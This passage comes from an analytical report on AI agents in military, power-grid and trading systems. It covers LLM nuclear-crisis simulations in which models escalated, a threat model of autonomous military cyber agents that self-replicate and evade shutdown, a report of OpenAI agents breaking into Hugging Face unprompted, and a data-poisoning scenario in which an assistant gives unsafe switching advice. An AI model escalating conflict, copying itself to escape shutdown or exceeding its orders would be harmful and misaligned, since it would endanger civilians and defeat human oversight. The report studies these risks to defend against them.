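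As of November 2026, no armed force appears to have publicly confirmed that an AI agent exceeded its mandate in a military operation. This is weak evidence of safety, because militaries are secretive and an agent's bad advice would be easier to hide than a lost aircraft. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish even a summary of its F/A-18 investigation, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

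### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Because little is known about real operations, researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models control of invented nations. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. Most of them escalated, sometimes into arms races and in rare cases to using nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict the sudden escalations.

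*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two rival nuclear powers. There were 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action had been replaced knew about it.

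Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the one game it played against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each of four escalation levels.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

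There were so few games that the 7% in the last column represents one appearance and the 14% represents two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it only because the accident rule raised two of its choices to the maximum. Those choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, were already extreme.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

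Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions in a newer and much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and put them to eight models. They varied the country the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some versions and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military AI.

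In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, and some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. The added sentences, which warned of a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike, changed the rate by at most eight percentage points.

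The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be different. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

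The usual objection to this research is that games differ from real command systems. Payne's models had no allies to consult and no officers who might refuse an order, and every game ended with a winner. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions left out private messages to the adversary and requests for more information. They also had no human answers to compare with the models'. An earlier US–China wargame did compare models with national-security experts, and some of the models' responses were more aggressive.

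Both of the newer studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results support the objection. The model chose nuclear use in under 2% of single answers in one study, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games. Some of the difference comes from counting whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 2% chance on each would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap must come largely from the set-up, such as the rivalry, the deadlines and the role of national leader. Neither figure can therefore be used to estimate what the model would do in a real headquarters.

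The simulations are more relevant to advice than to launch decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. A model could still influence the options that reach those people, and a planning tool that regularly proposed nuclear threats might make such threats seem more normal. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test the complete tool, including its instructions and documents, with the officers who use it.

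### The argument about military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar, at the Australian National University, argue that the greater danger is in cyberspace. A rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself and needs neither. Their argument has five main steps:

1. AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack separately, from research on the target and writing malicious code to breaking in and keeping access.
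2. A planning program could combine those tools into an agent that runs an entire operation without people.
3. States have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, water and fuel, because the threat of civilian disruption gives them leverage. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Competition would encourage states to deploy early, before enough testing.
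4. An agent could copy itself or spread parts of its model over many machines, so that shutting down some of them wouldn't stop it.
5. If such an agent escaped or went beyond its orders, defenders might never be sure they had removed it, and it could keep attacking essential services.

In June 2025 the second step was still largely a forecast. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent. They thought the least developed stage of an attack was the final one, when the agent decides what to do with its access. That stage looks more feasible now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without a person directing the attack.

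The incident also shows that the fourth premise is the weakest. OpenAI could shut its agents down because they depended on computers it controlled. To survive a shutdown, an agent would have to run a large model on other people's machines for long periods without anyone noticing. Dubber and Lazar concede that splitting a model across distant computers causes delays and requires moving a lot of data between them, but they describe these as engineering problems that well-resourced states might solve within a few years.

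They reply to doubts about detection by citing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that victims noticed too late, and suggest that an agent could limit full copies to idle or neglected machines. But a theft can finish before anybody investigates, whereas a running model keeps using expensive chips and electricity. They also draw a comparison with WannaCry and NotPetya, self-spreading programs, or worms, that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. These are good evidence that simple code can do enormous harm, but much weaker evidence that an intelligent agent could hide, because each worm was only a few hundred kilobytes and had no large model to carry.

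The third step also needs support. States attack infrastructure, but a military usually wants to choose when an attack happens and to keep its methods secret. An agent that spread by itself would put both at risk, so commanders have a reason to limit its independence, although a desperate government might accept the risk.

Dubber and Lazar argue that states should protect these tools from theft, keep them away from proxy groups and persuade researchers to think carefully before publishing components. They say defenders should develop ways to detect when an agent copies itself, lure it into isolated machines and feed it corrupted data, while infrastructure operators should separate their networks and keep manual controls and offline records. They doubt that a treaty would work, because a state can't prove what cyber weapons it has without revealing the weaknesses those weapons exploit.

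The last group of remedies is the easiest to justify, because separate networks and manual controls also protect against ordinary criminals and worms. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that this advice is old and that operators have often ignored it because of the cost.

### Directive 3000.09 and supplier contracts

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers very little of this. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, since the directive doesn't require a person to approve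 each shot.

The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case needed this clarity, since by Hawley's account the director either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case, and the requirement doesn't apply to some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery would probably qualify for that exemption.

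For AI agents, the directive's two most important omissions are cyber capabilities, which it expressly excludes, and systems that aren't weapons. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a power company's network. It also doesn't cover an agent that recommends targets to a planner, unless the agent is part of a weapon system. The directive's testing and review rules don't apply to these agents, but other law and policy still do, including the laws of war.

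Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also open to interpretation. Hawley writes that an older requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air-defence systems because nobody had clearly defined it and developers felt they met it by having someone at the console. The newer phrase could have as little effect unless the Pentagon tests whether operators can catch errors at the speed they will face in combat.

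Suppliers can limit how their AI is used through contracts, but their bargaining position has weakened. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its January 2026 strategy called for new AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in March Anthropic went to court.

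OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and published part of it. The published text barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends heavily on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require human approval of each attack, so the clause may not either. The Pentagon can also change its policy without OpenAI's consent.

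### How a military failure could reach the economy

NotPetya is the closest precedent. Western governments say Russian military intelligence released it through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It also disabled computers at companies far from the conflict, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It is unclear whether its makers intended this. NotPetya contained no AI and people released it deliberately, so it is evidence of how far a military cyber weapon can spread, but not of how likely an AI agent is to exceed its orders.

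A military failure could also disrupt businesses if a serious fault forced a shared supplier to withdraw a model from all its customers at short notice. In a crisis, bad advice from a planning agent could contribute to an attack that closed a port or an air route. Both scenarios are plausible, but there is no confirmed case of either involving an AI agent.

The Patriot inquiries describe deaths, lost aircraft and a weakened air defence, but don't mention wider economic damage. The crisis simulations measure escalation and don't model trade or output. The $14 billion figure for the 2017 worms gives some idea of how large the losses could be, but there is no comparable evidence of how often a military agent might cause them.

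## The power grid: the Virginia disconnection of 2024, and how control systems are proved safe

A power grid must balance generation and demand from second to second, faster than people can act, so engineers automated much of this work decades before AI agents existed. The controls are operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. On 10 July 2024, automatic controls at data centres in Northern Virginia took about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid within a minute and a half, more than most nuclear reactors produce. No AI agent was involved, and the equipment did what its owners had set it to do.

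### Six faults in 82 seconds

The event began at about 7 p.m., when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and short-circuited it. Protection equipment cut the line off in 42 milliseconds. This account comes from the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and Canada.

Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, for instance when a branch brushes a wire and falls away, so the equipment automatically reconnects the line in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent. The equipment at each end of the line tried to reconnect it three times, and every attempt caused another short circuit that reduced voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

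| Seconds after the first fault | Cause of the voltage dip | Length of the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arrester fails | 42 milliseconds |
| 0.5 | Both ends reconnect together | 66 milliseconds |
| 15.9 | First end, second attempt | 58 milliseconds |
| 21.3 | Other end, second attempt | 50 milliseconds |
| 76.2 | First end, third attempt | 66 milliseconds |
| 81.7 | Other end, third attempt | 59 milliseconds |

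Data centres use backup power to protect their computers and cooling from voltage dips. In the most common designs, a battery takes over at once and returns the load to the grid when the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only for a moment. But many owners had added a rule that after a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in a minute, the site moves to its backup supply and stays there until a person switches it back.

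The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Some other sites used a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and sites with this type of backup also usually need a person to reconnect them to the grid.

When demand disappears, generators briefly produce too much power and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to the normal 60 in about four minutes, while voltage reached 7% above its nominal level. Operators brought voltage back to normal by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise it. NERC considered neither rise dangerous, but it warns that a larger loss of demand could be, and that reconnecting so much demand too quickly could also cause trouble.

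The counting rule makes sense for a single building, since repeated dips may be the start of a long outage and batteries run down quickly. Automatic reconnection is also reasonable for a single power line, but NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the two. This was a common-mode failure, because data centres with equipment from different suppliers had similar rules and received the same signal. Grid planners had prepared mainly for the sudden loss of power stations, so they had not expected to lose this much demand at once.

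### A larger loss in 2026

NERC's slides *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) call the counting rule "3 strikes you're out". PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., reports that about another 1,500 MW disconnected in the same area on 17 February 2025. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* gives a higher figure of 1,800 MW, citing NERC's chief engineer.

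The largest loss of load so far came on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage and led others using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM measured an overall fall in demand of about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two waves combined. Its operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, bringing the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC's standards allow 30. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

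The 2026 event was partly a cascade, because the first group's disconnection created the condition that caused the second to disconnect. Agents that manage electricity use could cause something similar even if they shared no written rule. If thousands of them ran on the same model and received the same price signal, they might all cut their demand within the same few seconds.

NERC recommends that grid companies obtain models of how large users respond to faults, study how much demand a single fault could remove, and account for this when they set up automatic reconnection. All three measures apply to data centres as a group. Testing one data centre would not have revealed the risk of many disconnecting at once, because its backup system would have worked correctly.

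Binding rules have been slow to arrive. NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres during any of these events. Six days before the 2026 loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first set by the end of the year. The first set won't include a requirement to stay connected through brief disturbances. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas's grid operator is already putting mandatory rules into effect (Bell, 2026, *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*).

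### Whether agents control grid equipment

The agents that grid companies and their suppliers have described in public mostly read and analyse data. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, a German research institute, has built a control-room agent called GridCompanion that takes data from existing systems but cannot operate the grid. Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future* describes a pilot of an agent with three German grid operators, which began in February 2026 and could lead to a working system in one or two years. The agent does the usual analysis, and staff make the decision. Such agents appeal partly because new control-room operators are scarce and take one to two years to train.

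In the United States, Duke Energy uses agents to prepare studies of whether new power plants can connect to its network. Amazon, which supplies the agents, says they cut about two weeks of data preparation to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional software still does the physics calculations, and engineers make the final decisions.

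The trade publisher Haufe argues that the right to change data matters more than whether a supplier calls its product an agent. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* (roughly, "From assistant to autonomous agent") describes a pilot in which software requests missing documents and copies details from them into a network company's planning data, and staff check the result. The software is further from the breakers than GridCompanion but could do more harm, because a wrong entry in those records could eventually lead a digging crew to a live cable.

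Schäfer and Kummerow, also at Fraunhofer, report that their agent consistently relieved overloaded lines in a simulated grid by rerouting power or adjusting transformers.

None of these projects lets an agent built on a language model operate live equipment, although utilities may have other projects that they haven't made public. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, while companies typically keep language models on their business networks. The German energy industry also uses "agent" for groups of rule-following control programs, so a report that agents are running part of a grid may not be about language models.

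### An unsafe switching recommendation

An agent without access to the breakers can still cause harm if a person follows its advice. Thapa and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a high-voltage transmission company installs an assistant to help with incidents and maintenance. Most steps in the case have some precedent, though not always one involving AI.

| Step in the scenario | Closest precedent | How it differs |
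|---|---|---|
| The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, network notes and suppliers' advice | The German control-room pilot | Small scale |
| An attacker tampers with one of those sources or with a model update | NotPetya's spread through accounting software | No AI model was involved |
| The assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe | AI agents that ordered the wrong treatment in simulated hospital records | Not a grid, and no real patients |
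| An operator who is short of time accepts it | Patriot crews in 2003 | Fixed rules, not a language model |
| The action puts stress on neighbouring networks | The European blackout of November 2006 | People made the decision |
| Other tools reuse the wrong information, which delays containment | The North American blackout of August 2003 | An ordinary software fault, with missing information more than false information |

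The two blackouts are the most useful precedents because they show how much damage the later steps can do. In 2006 the German company E.ON Netz switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. Its staff didn't know the safety limit a neighbouring company had set at the far end of another line. That line overloaded and disconnected, and about 15 million European households lost power. In 2003 alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without warning, so its operators didn't realise they were losing lines. That blackout affected about 50 million people.

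These precedents make each step believable, but they don't show how likely the whole chain is. An attacker would have to corrupt the right document, the assistant would have to use it at a bad moment, and every later check would have to fail. However, an out-of-date network diagram could lead to the same recommendation without any attacker.

Thapa and colleagues use the case to explain their framework, which divides risk into five parts: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, the ways bad data or models get in, the spread of failures between systems, the loss of effective control, and an organisation's ability to respond. They argue that labels such as "prompt injection" or "data poisoning" identify pieces of the failure without explaining how a bad document leads to a problem for the grid. This criticism is fair, and the five parts work well as a checklist. But the framework is qualitative,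 so an operator cannot use it to calculate whether the risk is acceptable.

### A protection layer the agent cannot change

Engineers usually assume that the more complex part of a system will sometimes be wrong, so they put a separate, simple safeguard behind it. A protective relay, for example, measures the current on a line and opens a breaker within hundredths of a second, without human approval, if the current passes a set limit. If an operator follows bad advice and overloads a line, the relay disconnects the line before the overload destroys equipment.

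This works only if the safeguard is independent. It needs its own processor and power supply, and its own sensor so that one false reading can't affect both layers. The agent must be unable to change the limit, so engineers might require a physical key or a visit to the substation for any new setting. In the switching scenario, the bad recommendation may itself alter protection settings, and an operator who allowed that would remove the safeguard when it was needed.

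But relays protect equipment, and this can conflict with maintaining the power supply. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to other lines and may overload them too. Both blackouts spread this way. The data centres' transfer rules similarly protected the computers but disturbed the grid.

Grid companies therefore also check a switching action before anyone carries it out. Software calculates where the power would flow afterwards, and whether the grid could still lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. The software is more complicated than a relay, but it gives the same result for the same inputs, and engineers can inspect its method. Its main weakness is that it needs an accurate description of the network.

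### Safety integrity levels

Engineers rate the dependability of such a safeguard using safety integrity levels, defined in the international standard IEC 61508. A level applies to a complete safety function, such as a sensor, a logic unit and a valve that together stop a boiler from exploding. Power stations use these levels more than transmission networks do, because grid companies usually rely on duplicate relays and their own reliability rules.

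| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour, if in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

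The middle column applies to safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year. If a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once in ten years, a level 2 safeguard would reduce explosions to between one in 1,000 years and one in 10,000 years.

These probabilities mainly describe random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. A design mistake in software causes a failure every time the same conditions arise, so the standard sets rules for how software is developed. Developers write down exactly what the software must do, have others review their work, and test the software against those requirements, using stricter methods at higher levels. A language model doesn't fit this process well, because its developers train its behaviour instead of specifying it line by line. An operator who wants to use one has to rely much more on testing.

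### What a clean test record can support

Suppose an agent has an unknown chance *p* of making a dangerous error on each task. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

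After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000, the highest failure rate allowed at safety integrity level 4, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a safeguard in constant use, this kind of testing soon becomes impractical, since level 3 would require 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

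Even a rate of one dangerous recommendation in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, an agent that made 50 switching recommendations a day would make a dangerous one about every 20 days. If a separate safeguard missed only one in 1,000 of those, and its failures were unrelated to the agent's, one recommendation in a million would be dangerous and get through, or about one every 55 years. Reaching that rate with two modest layers is much easier than proving it for the agent alone, which would take about 3 million trials without a dangerous recommendation.

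The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred versions of one problem provide far less evidence than 300 different problems, a weakness that the hospital benchmark MedAgentBench also had. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure.

A model update weakens the result because the earlier trials tested a different system. The new version may well be better overall and still fail a task that the old one handled correctly, so strictly the count of trials restarts at zero. Rerunning 3,000 simulated tasks might take only a night, but an operator can't quickly repeat a year of experience on a live grid. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the operator may not know that it has changed.

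Unfamiliar situations are harder to test. If 1% of the trials involve emergencies, 3,000 error-free trials include only about 30 emergencies, so the error rate in an emergency could still be as high as 10%. Engineers can add more storms and equipment failures to the tests, but only of kinds they have thought of. Before 2024 few would have included the sudden loss of 1,500 MW of data-centre demand. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI in infrastructure copes with variation that resembles its training data but may behave unpredictably in a crisis that doesn't.

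### A safety case for drafting switching plans

No single test can prove a system safe, so engineers in many high-risk industries write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For example, a utility might use an AI agent to draft switching plans for scheduled maintenance. Each plan lists which switches to open and close, and in what order, so that a crew can work on a dead line while customers get their power by another route. A safety case for this hypothetical agent might contain the following.

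| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | Crews and customers face no more risk than with plans that engineers write by hand |
| Limits | Planned work in one district, and no storms, faults or emergency repairs. The agent can read records and save drafts but can't send commands to equipment |
| Hazards | A plan leaves a line live where people will work, overloads another line, or cuts off a hospital |
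| Safeguards outside the agent | Software calculates power flows and rejects overloads. An engineer approves each step. Interlocks block forbidden combinations of switches. The crew tests the line for voltage and earths it before touching it |
| Evidence | Results from 3,000 varied test plans, the share of deliberately planted errors that engineers catch on normal shifts, and failed attempts to operate equipment with the agent's login |
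| Assumptions | The network diagram is accurate, and the supplier doesn't change the model without notice |
| Reasons to reopen the case | A new model version, a major change to the network, or a dangerous draft |
| Fallback | Engineers write the plans themselves, and do so regularly to stay in practice |

Someone outside the project should then look for the weakest part of the argument, which here is probably the network diagram. The agent, the flow calculation and the engineer all rely on it, so one missing connection could make all three wrong. The crew's voltage test measures the line itself, so it protects the crew even if the diagram is wrong, but it would not prevent the plan from cutting off a hospital by mistake.

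A utility that has never counted the dangerous errors in its hand-written plans also can't show that the agent's plans are as safe. Collecting those figures first would be useful even if the utility then decided not to use the agent.

The limits in the table are an example of what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, which means restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and the harm an error can do. They also recommend having a way to reverse an action. In the drafting example, reversal is easy until somebody carries out the plan, because nobody has operated a switch yet.

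### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The main official advice on AI in control systems came out on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers machine learning, language models and agents in operational technology. Separate guidance from May 2026 covers agents in general.

Its clearest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies give two reasons: AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and it can invent plausible information that misleads an operator. They also advise owners to:

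- limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it
- set performance limits below which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control
- send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into it
- test on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems with real hardware, before any trial in production
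- record the AI's actions under an identity of its own
- require suppliers to disclose AI features in their products and let the operator turn them off

Sending data out of the control network in one direction only is especially valuable, because an agent that can't reach the network can't operate anything on it. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would make the manual fallback much less useful.

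The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a failure rate that an AI system must meet. An owner could follow all of it and still not know whether 300 tests without a failure were enough. The agencies also call it an open question whether the available techniques for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for operational technology.

Sharma and Pursiainen would allow more autonomy than CISA in some cases. They accept full automation for tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing loads within milliseconds, provided that the system has built-in safety limits and a fallback. When service is being restored after a failure, they want a person to approve each high-consequence action, and in a crisis they want people to set the goals and limits. The disagreement with CISA matters less for today's agents because a large language model usually takes seconds to respond, which is too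 slow for the millisecond tasks.

### Functional safety standards for AI

Functional safety standards, which deal with physical harm from faulty control systems, have only begun to cover AI. One of them, IEC 61508, mostly predates modern machine learning. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, but has no method for judging a neural network.

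The standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, in 2024. It discusses how to use AI in safety functions and, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, how to put conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. It also sorts AI technologies by how far engineers can assess them with existing safety standards. A large language model would probably fall into the group that is hardest to assess. The report offers only guidance, so suppliers can't demonstrate compliance with it as they can with IEC 61508.

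A second document from 2024, TS 8200, covers controllability, meaning whether people can observe an AI system's state and take over from it. It also covers how to verify that the handover works. This verification would be useful evidence in a safety case, but an operator can take control successfully and still be too late to prevent harm.

In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting a fuller specification, TS 22440, with three planned parts covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. For operational technology, CISA and its partners list several European AI standards, but these concern cybersecurity, and the agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial control. Until a dedicated standard is ready, a grid company that wants an agent to control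 equipment will have to build much of the safety argument itself.

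## Knight Capital's 45 minutes: automated trading and financial stability

Stockbrokers, like grid companies, automated much of their work long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made trades that nobody had asked for. It ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The program was ordinary software that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent. Knight nearly failed, but the stock market kept working.

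### The server that a technician missed

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to take part. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The new code went into SMARS, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

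Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to a different part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, the old function had no way of stopping if anything switched it on. The failure then took four steps:

1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule that anybody should.
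2. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
3. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after customers had received all their shares.
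4. Staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

Knight's staff tried to fix the failure by undoing the latest change, as programmers often do. This works if the previous version was safe, but at Knight the previous version was the problem. Disconnecting SMARS first would have been safer because it didn't require a correct diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

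### Ten million dollars a minute

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

In terms of the loss formula, SMARS made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes at an average loss of $115 each, or roughly $10.2 million a minute. A single $115 loss would hardly matter to a large broker, so nearly all the damage came from the speed of trading and the time it took to stop it.

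If the losses had built up at a constant rate, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have cut the total to about $51 million. The loss might have been even lower, since a small unwanted position is usually easier to sell without moving the price.

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit. The limit could have worked, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace, SMARS would have passed it in less than a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. They also couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from because the account mixed positions from several sources.

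Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices to the market using leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Why the loss stayed with one firm

The loss left Knight short of the capital a broker must hold. Investors put in about $400 million within a week, and in July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million.

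Knight's errors also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But whenever Knight paid too much for a share, the seller gained. Most of the $460 million therefore went to other traders, so the economy probably lost much less than Knight did.

Knight's buying and selling also nearly balanced, so it didn't push the whole market in one direction. More importantly, the SEC's findings give no sign that other firms' programs joined in. If Knight had been unable to pay for its trades, the firms on the other side would have had to absorb some of its losses.

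### The flash crash of May 2010

The flash crash two years earlier did spread. On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices, already down over 4% for the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

It began with a large but legitimate sale. Waddell & Reed, an investment manager, used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued the contracts at over $4 billion.

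High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, couldn't find enough buyers and started trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades raised the volume, and the sale program was set to sell more when volume rose. If two firms pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, a program like this doubles its selling, even though there are no new buyers.

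Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Unlike Knight's failure, this cascade didn't require any program to malfunction.

CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. These percentages understate the sale's size, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. But CME was right that one seller doesn't explain everything. Chilton, then a commissioner at the futures regulator, also concluded that there was no single culprit, since worrying news from Europe had already made buyers scarce.

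CME's automatic safeguard worked well. It paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for most people to reconsider anything, but it interrupted the exchange of orders between the programs and gave buyers a chance to return.

### Which market controls would stop an AI agent

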